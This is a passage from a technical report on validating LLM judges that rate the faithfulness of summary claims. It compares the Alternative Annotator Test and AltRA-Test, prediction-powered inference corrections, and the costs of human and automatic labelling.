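For example, suppose readers A and B accept a claim, reader C rejects it and the rater accepts it. With C left out, the rater matches both remaining readers and C matches neither, so the rater wins. With A left out, the rater and A each match B but not C, so they tie.

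Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, with 30 as the minimum for the *t*-test. When they varied the margin for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with a margin below 0.05.

They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, photographs of skin lesions and news summaries. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed with a plain prompt. On the news summaries, at least one passed when the prompt included four labeled examples. No model passed on the remaining dataset, where the task was to judge which of two chatbot conversations was better.

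Researchers in other areas have adopted the test. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used it to justify two language-model judges, with three graduate students labeling 50 items for each task. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also used three graduate students, with a margin of 0.15. Fifty items may be enough for those tasks, but if 10% of claims are unfaithful, a sample of 50 claims contains only about five errors.

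### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the rater with individual annotators, so each annotator must label a reasonable number of the same items. This is hard to arrange for long documents because one person can check only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for the new version in *ALTRA-TEST*, which ignores who wrote each label. The new version needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items.

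The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with replacement. For each item drawn, it picks three human labels and makes a copy in which the rater's label replaces one of them. It then measures agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) in the all-human panels and in the mixed ones. The rater can lower agreement by up to 10% of the human disagreement:

adjusted gap = mixed agreement − human agreement + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

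The rater passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in at least about 95% of the samples. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so mixed agreement has to stay reliably above 0.56. This is a non-inferiority test, so the rater can be worse than people as long as the difference is smaller than the margin.

Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the true labels. On tasks with four possible labels, the test passed 88% of raters that were more accurate than the simulated people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate raters. With only two labels, such as "faithful" and "unfaithful," it passed 82% of the more accurate raters even with 200 items.

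They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 if each model used its best prompt. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. That figure is an average over many kinds of task, most with more than two labels, and none of the datasets involved checking claims against a long document.

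The two tests can disagree. On ratings of news summaries by three experts, six of eleven models passed the older Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.1, but only two passed AltRA-Test. Qwen3-8B beat all three experts on the older test, yet adding its labels lowered agreement from 0.60 to 0.51. Researchers could choose whichever test gives the answer they want, so it would be better to choose the test and margin before seeing any results.

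### What it would cost to run them on book summaries

Neither test can use most of Kim and colleagues' 3,158 claims, because only one reader labeled them. A second reader labeled 115 of the claims, but AltRA-Test needs three labels. Calderon and colleagues advise against running their test with only two annotators, because one person's quirks would then become the standard.

Hiring two more readers for each of the 26 books would cost $10,400 at the original fee, if enough people had already read the books. Otherwise, the developer would also have to pay people to read them. The table assumes ten novels, three readers per novel, $1.65 per label and $106 for each reading of an average novel.

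| Claims | Unfaithful claims, at 10% | Labels | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $495 | $3,180 | $3,675 |
| 300 | 30 | $1,485 | $3,180 | $4,665 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $4,950 | $3,180 | $8,130 |

Once readers know a book, extra claims about it cost little to check. Taking all 100 claims from a single novel would cut the total to $813, but the result would be weak evidence about other novels. It would also look more certain than it is, because both tests treat claims about the same book as independent. AltRA-Test could address this by resampling whole books instead of single claims, though Omar and colleagues didn't try this.

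Professional documents cost more to annotate. For the 400-page bridge inquiry, each expert would need 8.4 hours to read the findings and 9 hours to check 100 claims. Three experts at $100 an hour would cost about $5,200 for this one document. A rater that passes on novels also needs a separate test on official reports. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a rater separately in each domain and reporting the number of domains in which it passes.

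These prices are for testing labels on single claims. To test scores for whole summaries, each item is a summary, so 100 items with three readers who already know the books would cost $12,000. To test a ranking directly, each item is a summarizer, and 30 summarizers with 26 summaries each would cost $93,600. Ranking is therefore the most expensive use to validate this way, although it may demand the least of a rater. A more practical check is to measure the rater's detection and false-alarm rates separately for a few summarizers and see whether each rate is similar across them.

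### Can a program pass by calling every claim faithful?

Suppose that 10% of claims are unfaithful and the three readers are always right. A program that answers "faithful" every time ties with the left-out reader on 90% of claims and loses the other 10%, so the reader's advantage is 0.10. With 100 claims and the expert margin of 0.2:

*t* = (0.10 − 0.20) / (0.30 / √100) ≈ −3.3

That is easily significant, so the program beats all three readers and passes the Alternative Annotator Test even though it catches no errors. With a margin of 0.15, it fails on 100 claims but passes on 200. With a margin of 0.1, it fails if the readers make no mistakes.

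The recommended margins make this worse for long documents. Calderon and colleagues advise larger margins when human labels are expensive, such as for lengthy documents. But a program that flags nothing can never trail the readers by more than the share of claims they reject, so it passes the test whenever the margin is well above that share.

Something close to this happened in their experiments. In the news summary dataset, 89% of the human ratings for consistency (the dataset's name for faithfulness) were the top score of 5. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave 97% of summaries a 5. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ratings, yet it beat all three experts. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.62, but it beat none of them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a rater that always answers 5 would pass.

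AltRA-Test is much harder for a poor rater to pass because it corrects for chance agreement. If each reader independently mislabels 4.6% of claims, the rate estimated earlier from the two readers who shared a book, human agreement is 0.63 and a rater has to keep mixed agreement above 0.59. The table shows what each test would measure in a very large sample, calculated from the detection and false-alarm rates in the studies of book summaries.

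| Rater | Errors caught | Readers' advantage (must be below the margin of 0.1 to 0.2) | Mixed agreement (must be above 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "faithful" | 0% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus with the whole book | 59% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 71% | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| A fourth reader like the other three | 95% | 0.00 | 0.63 |

All four readers would pass the Alternative Annotator Test with any of the recommended margins, given enough claims, but only the fourth would pass AltRA-Test. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a program that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was near zero. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

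Calderon and colleagues also offer a variant for cases with a single expert, but on the figures from Kim and colleagues' study of book summaries, a program that always answered "faithful" would easily pass it. The variant treats the expert's labels as correct and compares how often the rater and a less expert person match them. In Kim and colleagues' study, the second readers agreed with the first on 91.3% of claims. On the 723 claims in the rater test, Claude 3 Opus agreed with the readers 91.8% of the time, and the program would have agreed 90.5% of the time. The two sets of claims came from different books, so the comparison is rough.

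Calderon and colleagues suggest one way to close this loophole, which is to give claims with rare labels more weight so that faithful and unfaithful claims count equally in total. If the readers are always right, their advantage then equals 1 minus the rater's balanced accuracy. The program that always answers "faithful" trails by 0.50 and fails. VeriTrail, with a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, trails by 0.16, which is within the expert margin. But the weighting makes the test depend heavily on a few unfaithful claims. If a sample of 100 has 10 unfaithful claims, the weighted sample is only as informative as 36 equally weighted claims, and VeriTrail would need about 1,100 claims to pass.

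Another option is to build a sample in which half of the claims are unfaithful. One reader could label 1,000 claims for $1,650, and two more could then label the roughly 100 rejected claims and 100 of the accepted ones for $660. The total of $2,310 is less than half of the $4,950 it would cost to have all three label everything. However, the second and third readers would not see most of the errors the first reader missed, and the developer would have to recalculate precision for the true error rate.

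It makes sense to set a separate minimum for the detection rate, whichever test a developer uses. In the example above, a rater with no false alarms could pass AltRA-Test while missing about a third of the errors. That might be acceptable for comparing summarizers, but not for approving a legal summary.

Testing whether a rater meets a required detection rate takes far more than 100 ordinary claims, because only the unfaithful ones count toward that rate. If a sample contains 10 unfaithful claims and the rater catches all of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still extends down to 69%. With 100 unfaithful claims, the rater would have to catch at least 88 for the lower end of the interval to reach 80%.

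### When the readers miss errors

Both tests reward a rater for agreeing with people, which is the wrong goal if people miss errors. The study of short stories showed that annotators can agree almost perfectly and still overlook many unfaithful summaries. If three readers miss an error that the rater catches, the catch counts against the rater in both tests. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible rater under their test always gives the annotators' majority label, even when the majority is wrong.

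In AltRA-Test, the margin shrinks as human agreement rises. If three readers agree on every label but all miss the same three errors, the margin is zero, and a rater that is always right fails. Omar and colleagues say that their test can't detect errors that the rater shares with people. They also simulated people who tended to choose the same wrong label while the rater did not. AltRA-Test then passed 91% of the better raters, down from 98%. The Alternative Annotator Test passed 18% of the worse raters.

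Researchers can compare both the rater and the human annotators with labels that experts have adjudicated. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that does this, using the adjudicated label in place of the other annotators and setting the margin to zero. It counts how many people the rater outperforms, which can be more informative than comparing averages. If a rater scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the rater beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

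Omar and colleagues could check AltRA-Test against known answers on one dataset, a collection of small photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people only had to choose among ten kinds of object, and they labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. They may do much worse when they have to notice rare errors in a summary of a novel.

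Adjudication still relies on someone noticing the error. A developer can avoid this by planting errors, changing claims known to be faithful so that the source no longer supports them. For the bridge inquiry, "Inspectors found cracks in March 2017" could become "Inspectors found cracks in May 2017." Because the developer already knows these claims are false, they can directly measure the share that the rater catches. Pham and colleagues estimate that paying someone who knows the book to write a false claim costs about $1.70. At that rate, 100 planted errors would cost $170, about a tenth of the price of finding 100 natural errors when 10% of claims are unfaithful.

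Planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones, so they should imitate the errors that summarizers make. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, 39% of unfaithful claims misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, 32% misdescribed an event and 11% got a cause wrong. One summary said that a woman's abusive ex-boyfriend became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, when he was actually suspected because he had abused her. To plant a similar error, a writer would keep the event and change only its cause.

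Planting an unsupported claim takes more care than planting a contradiction. Before adding an invented letter from the chief engineer, the writer has to be sure that no such letter appears anywhere in the 400 pages. Even a carefully made set of planted errors may leave out the kinds of mistakes a new summarizer makes, so a high detection rate isn't enough to approve a rater, though a low one is a good reason to reject it.

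Planted errors can test the readers as well. If a developer hides 50 of them among the real claims and the readers catch only 35, the readers probably missed many errors in the real claims too. The developer then knows not to treat their labels as the truth, and can compare the rater with each reader on the known errors.

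## Combining a small human sample with automatic ratings

An automatic rater that fails the replacement tests can still reduce the number of human labels a developer needs. The rater labels every claim, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the sample to correct the rater's total. The corrected estimate is sound even if the rater is poor, although a poor rater saves very little work.

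Developers need this correction even when a rater agrees well with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between groups that didn't differ. Statistical tests on a rater's uncorrected yes-or-no labels should have found a difference 5% of the time. They could find one about 37% of the time, even with a rater whose kappa was 0.81, which is usually considered almost perfect agreement.

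### Two corrections

Suppose an automatic rater has labeled 10,000 claims and flagged 12% of them. The rater and a group of readers have both labeled another 500 claims, chosen at random from the same summaries.

| | Rater flags | Rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers say unfaithful | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Readers say faithful | 15 | 415 | 430 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

The readers' labels alone give an error rate of 14%. But the rater flagged 13% of the sample and 12% of the large set, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the large set.

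The older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the measured-rate formula for the true rate:

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the sample, the detection rate is 50/70 = 71.4% and the false-alarm rate is 15/430 = 3.5%. The estimate is (0.12 − 0.035) / (0.714 − 0.035) = 12.5%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which adds the rater's average error to its total:

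error rate = flagged share in the large set + average of (human label − rater's label) in the sample

This gives 0.12 + (0.14 − 0.13) = 0.13, or 13%. The method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), needs no assumptions about why the rater makes mistakes, because the random sample measures their net effect. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

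A tuned version, PPI++, lets the developer decide how much weight, λ, to give the rater:

error rate = human average + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the sample)

With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ is close to the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged claims, which is 50/65 − 20/435 = 0.72 in this example. Because the large set is also a finite sample, the best λ is slightly lower, at 0.69. The tuned estimate is 0.14 + 0.69 × (0.12 − 0.13) = 13.3%.

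The three methods therefore adjust the readers' 14% by different amounts for the one-point gap between the two flagged shares. Rogan-Gladen lowers it by 1.5 points, ordinary PPI by 1 point and tuned PPI by 0.7 points.

### How precise the estimates are

In the formulas below, θ is the true error rate, p is the share of claims the rater flags, d is its detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. There are m claims with human labels and n with only the rater's. The squared correlation between the human and automatic labels is ρ², and v is the variance of their difference, which equals θ(1 − d) + (1 − θ)f − (θ − p)².

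| Method | Variance | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | θ(1 − θ) / m | 14.0% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | [p(1 − p)/n + (θd(1 − d) + (1 − θ)f(1 − f))/m] / (d − f)² | 12.5% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI | p(1 − p)/n + v/m | 13.0% | ±2.4 points |
| Tuned PPI | θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)] | 13.3% | ±2.2 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the rater, because it estimates two rates from the sample and divides by the difference between them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rogan-Gladen always has higher variance than PPI in large samples. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels, tuned PPI with the best λ reaches the lowest variance theoretically possible with the same data.

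Rogan-Gladen's practical advantage over PPI is that it can reuse one set of human labels across many summarizers, if the rater's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. PPI needs new labels for every summarizer, because a rater's average error changes with the summaries. If the assumption holds, a team with 20 checkpoints could label one set of summaries instead of 20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for the Rogan-Gladen correction and a way to choose the labeled examples that makes these intervals narrower.

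But the rates often change between summarizers, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them. If a developer underestimates the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, their estimate of a true 14% error rate will be about 1.3 points too high with VeriTrail and 4 points too high with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that lets the rates differ between parts of the data, which might help if a rater is worse at judging themes than events.

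### What VeriTrail and Gemini would save

If automatic ratings are free and unlimited, tuned PPI reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ². For yes-or-no labels:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(d − f)² / [p(1 − p)]

On FABLES+, where about 14% of claims are unfaithful, VeriTrail at *q* = 3 has a ρ² of 0.1204 × 0.672² / 0.1132 = 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.05 for Gemini 1.5 Pro given the whole book. The table shows how many human labels each method would need to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone.

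| Method | With VeriTrail | With Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,080 | 18,900 |
| PPI | 600 | 1,490 |
| Tuned PPI | 520 | 950 |

VeriTrail could replace almost half of the human labels, while Gemini could replace only one in twenty. Without tuning, adding Gemini's ratings would make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. Gemini's average rating was about right on these claims, but that doesn't help predict how a reader will rate a particular claim.

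The savings also shrink as summarizers improve. If VeriTrail's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its ρ² would fall to 0.33 at an error rate of 5% and 0.19 at 2%, because false alarms would make up a larger share of its flags. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. By that rule, VeriTrail would be useful for the FABLES+ summaries but not for summaries with an error rate of 2%.

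Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison. That is too few when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 30 claims is more likely than not to contain no errors.

The correction works only if people label a random sample of claims and the developer does not use that sample to improve the rater's prompt. If the prompt is tuned on the sample, the rater will look more accurate there than it is on the remaining claims, and the correction will be too small. The correction also cannot account for errors that human readers miss, since it only estimates what they would have found if they had checked every claim.

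### Claims from the same book

All these margins assume that claims are independent, but claims about the same book usually aren't. If the 500 labeled claims come from 21 summaries of different books and the correlation between claims in the same summary is 0.05, the tuned margin grows from ±2.2 to about ±3.3 points. If they come from only five books, with the same correlation within each book, it grows to about ±5.4 points.

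Resampling whole documents gives more realistic margins of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of scientific peer review, where an automatic judge decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. It applied the Rogan-Gladen correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of whole papers and new values for the judge's error rates. A developer checking book summaries would draw whole books instead. The study still had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for pairs of human reviews, because its labeled sample included none.

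### Comparing two summarizers

To compare two summarizers, a developer can apply PPI to the difference between their scores on each book. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human annotation saved is then the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A rater that predicts which books are hard to summarize, but not which model summarizes a given book better, would save little annotation in this comparison.

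A test of the method on machine translation used between 20 and 200 human-scored inputs and 800 that had only automatic scores. The 95% confidence intervals based on one language-model judge alone contained the true difference between the two systems only about 30% of the time. The PPI intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Giving the two systems different inputs raised the variance of the PPI estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, which is another reason to test both summarizers on the same books.

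The correction can also reveal an improvement that is hidden by a judge's bias. In a synthetic example from Arawjo, a new prompt made an AI tool's feedback shorter and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge was biased toward longer text and scored it 0.08 points lower. With only 15 human labels for each version, and without using any knowledge of the length bias, the correction estimated an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

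### Why a weak judge can at best halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many automatic labels the developer adds. The result applies to yes-or-no labels, human labels for a uniformly random sample, and methods whose estimates are correct on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time. Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

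For faithfulness, the evaluated model's score is the share of its claims that are faithful. The limit therefore applies whenever the rater is no more accurate than a program that calls every claim faithful. On FABLES+, such a program would be right about 86% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro is right 82% of the time, so the limit applies to it, though its actual saving is far smaller than the limit allows. VeriTrail is right 93% of the time, so the limit does not apply, but its ρ² is still below 0.5. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, VeriTrail would be right 96% of the time and the program 98%, so the limit would apply to VeriTrail too.

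In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that adding judges' yes-or-no labels never helped more than doubling the number of human labels would have, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give a probability instead helped somewhat. A judge can also save more human labels if checking the work is much easier than doing it, which may be true for a claim about a date but probably not for one about a novel's structure. The same limit applies when a developer uses crowdworkers as the cheap raters and experts as the standard.

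Noise in the human labels limits the saving further. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used essentially the same correction as tuned PPI on news summaries and answers to questions. It reduced costs by only 7% to 13%, partly because the automatic metrics of the time were poor. They also found that ratings of overall quality varied as much between annotators of the same summary as between summaries. With labels that noisy, even a perfect metric could at most halve the number needed.

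They measured writing quality, not faithfulness, and readers seem to agree more about faithfulness. If 14% of claims are unfaithful and readers randomly mislabel 4.6% of all claims, the rate estimated earlier from two readers' disagreements, a perfect automatic rater could save at most about 70% of the human labels.

### Having people check only the flagged claims

A developer who wants to find and fix errors, rather than estimate how many there are, can have people check only the claims that the rater flags. The cost of each error found is:

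cost per error = human price / precision + rater's price / (error rate × detection rate)

The table applies this to the 706 FABLES+ claims, 96 of them unfaithful, at $1.65 per human label, assuming that readers judge every claim correctly. The last column adds the prices Metropolitansky and Larson reported for running each rater.

| Claims that people check | Number | Errors found | Human cost per error | Total cost per error |
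|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 706 | 96 | $12.13 | $12.13 |
| Flagged by VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 90 | 68 | $2.18 | $14.64 |
| Flagged by VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 188 | 83 | $3.74 | $11.39 |
| Flagged by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 | 30 | $4.90 | $13.84 |

Selective review greatly reduces the human cost, but at those prices the cost of running the rater cancels out most or all of the saving. If a rater were as accurate as VeriTrail at *q* = 3 but cost 9 cents per claim, roughly the price of Claude Fable 5.2 with a cached book, the total would fall to about $3.12 per error.

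These figures also assume that the readers already know the books. VeriTrail flags about three of the 24 claims in a typical summary. Paying someone new to the novel to read it ($106) and check those three claims ($5) costs $111, compared with $146 for reading it and checking all 24.

Someone also needs to check a sample of the unflagged claims. VeriTrail passed 616 claims at *q* = 3, and 28 of them were unfaithful. If people saw only the flagged claims, they would confirm 68 errors and might conclude that the error rate was 9.6%, when it was 13.6%. They also couldn't tell if a new summarizer made more errors of a kind that VeriTrail misses.

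Suppose people check all 90 flagged claims and a random 150 of the 616 others. They should find about seven errors among the 150, which implies about 28 among all 616. The estimated total error rate is then 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the human labels cost $396. Labeling 240 claims at random would cost the same but give a margin of about 3.5 points and find only about 33 errors. The developer should mix the two groups and hide which claims the rater flagged, so that the flags don't influence the people checking.

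The same idea works if people check the claims a rater is least sure about, or those on which two raters disagree. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for buying an expensive label only when it is worth the cost. Claims the rater is confident about still need some chance of review, because those ratings may also be wrong. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which concerns tests of updated models, lets a judge direct people to suspicious cases as long as every eligible case keeps a minimum chance of selection. A bad judge can then waste labels without invalidating the result. The analysis must give more weight to claims that had a smaller chance of selection, which is what scaling up the seven errors did.

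### Dividing a fixed budget

For a developer who wants the most precise error rate for a given budget, the best split depends on the two prices and on ρ². If people label m claims and the rater labels N claims in total, including those m, the variance of tuned PPI is:

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N]

The total cost is m × human price + N × rater's price. Minimizing the variance for a fixed cost gives:

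N / m = √[ρ² / (1 − ρ²) × human price / rater's price]

A cheaper or more accurate rater should therefore label more claims for each human label. The table shows the best split of a $2,000 budget for three raters, assuming that human labels cost $1.65 each and 14% of claims are unfaithful. All three raters have VeriTrail's ρ² of 0.48.

| Rater's price per claim | Human labels | Claims rated automatically | 95% margin |
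|---|---|---|---|
| No rater | 1,212 | 0 | ±1.95 points |
| $1.20 (VeriTrail with GPT-4o) | 666 | 751 | ±2.56 points |
| $0.09 | 990 | 4,076 | ±1.72 points |
| $0.01 | 1,128 | 13,930 | ±1.51 points |

If automatic ratings cost $1.20 per claim, the developer would do better to spend the whole budget on people. If they cost 9 cents, the developer should spend $1,633 on human labels and $367 on automatic ones. Getting the same margin from people alone would cost about $2,570, so using the rater saves about 22%. The saving would be 48% if automatic ratings were free and unlimited. The 22% figure excludes the cost of generating the extra summaries and assumes that a 9-cent rater could match VeriTrail's accuracy.

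*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and estimates that its experiments should have used expensive reference labels for about 17% of cases instead of 5%. Using 5% still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at one-fourteenth the cost of using only expensive labels. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the problem to several raters at different prices. In its tests, which included a factuality task, the best plan relied on cheap raters when the budget was small and shifted toward more accurate ones as the budget grew.

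A rater is worth using only if its price, as a share of the human price, is below (1 − √(1 − ρ²))² / ρ². At a ρ² of 0.48, this limit is about 16%, or 27 cents when a human label costs $1.65. Gemini, with a ρ² of 0.05, would have to cost less than about 2 cents, but it cost 38 cents. The limit rises with the price of human labor, so for documents like the 400-page bridge inquiry, where one expert charges about $44 per claim, a rater with VeriTrail's accuracy would be worth using at up to about $7 per claim.
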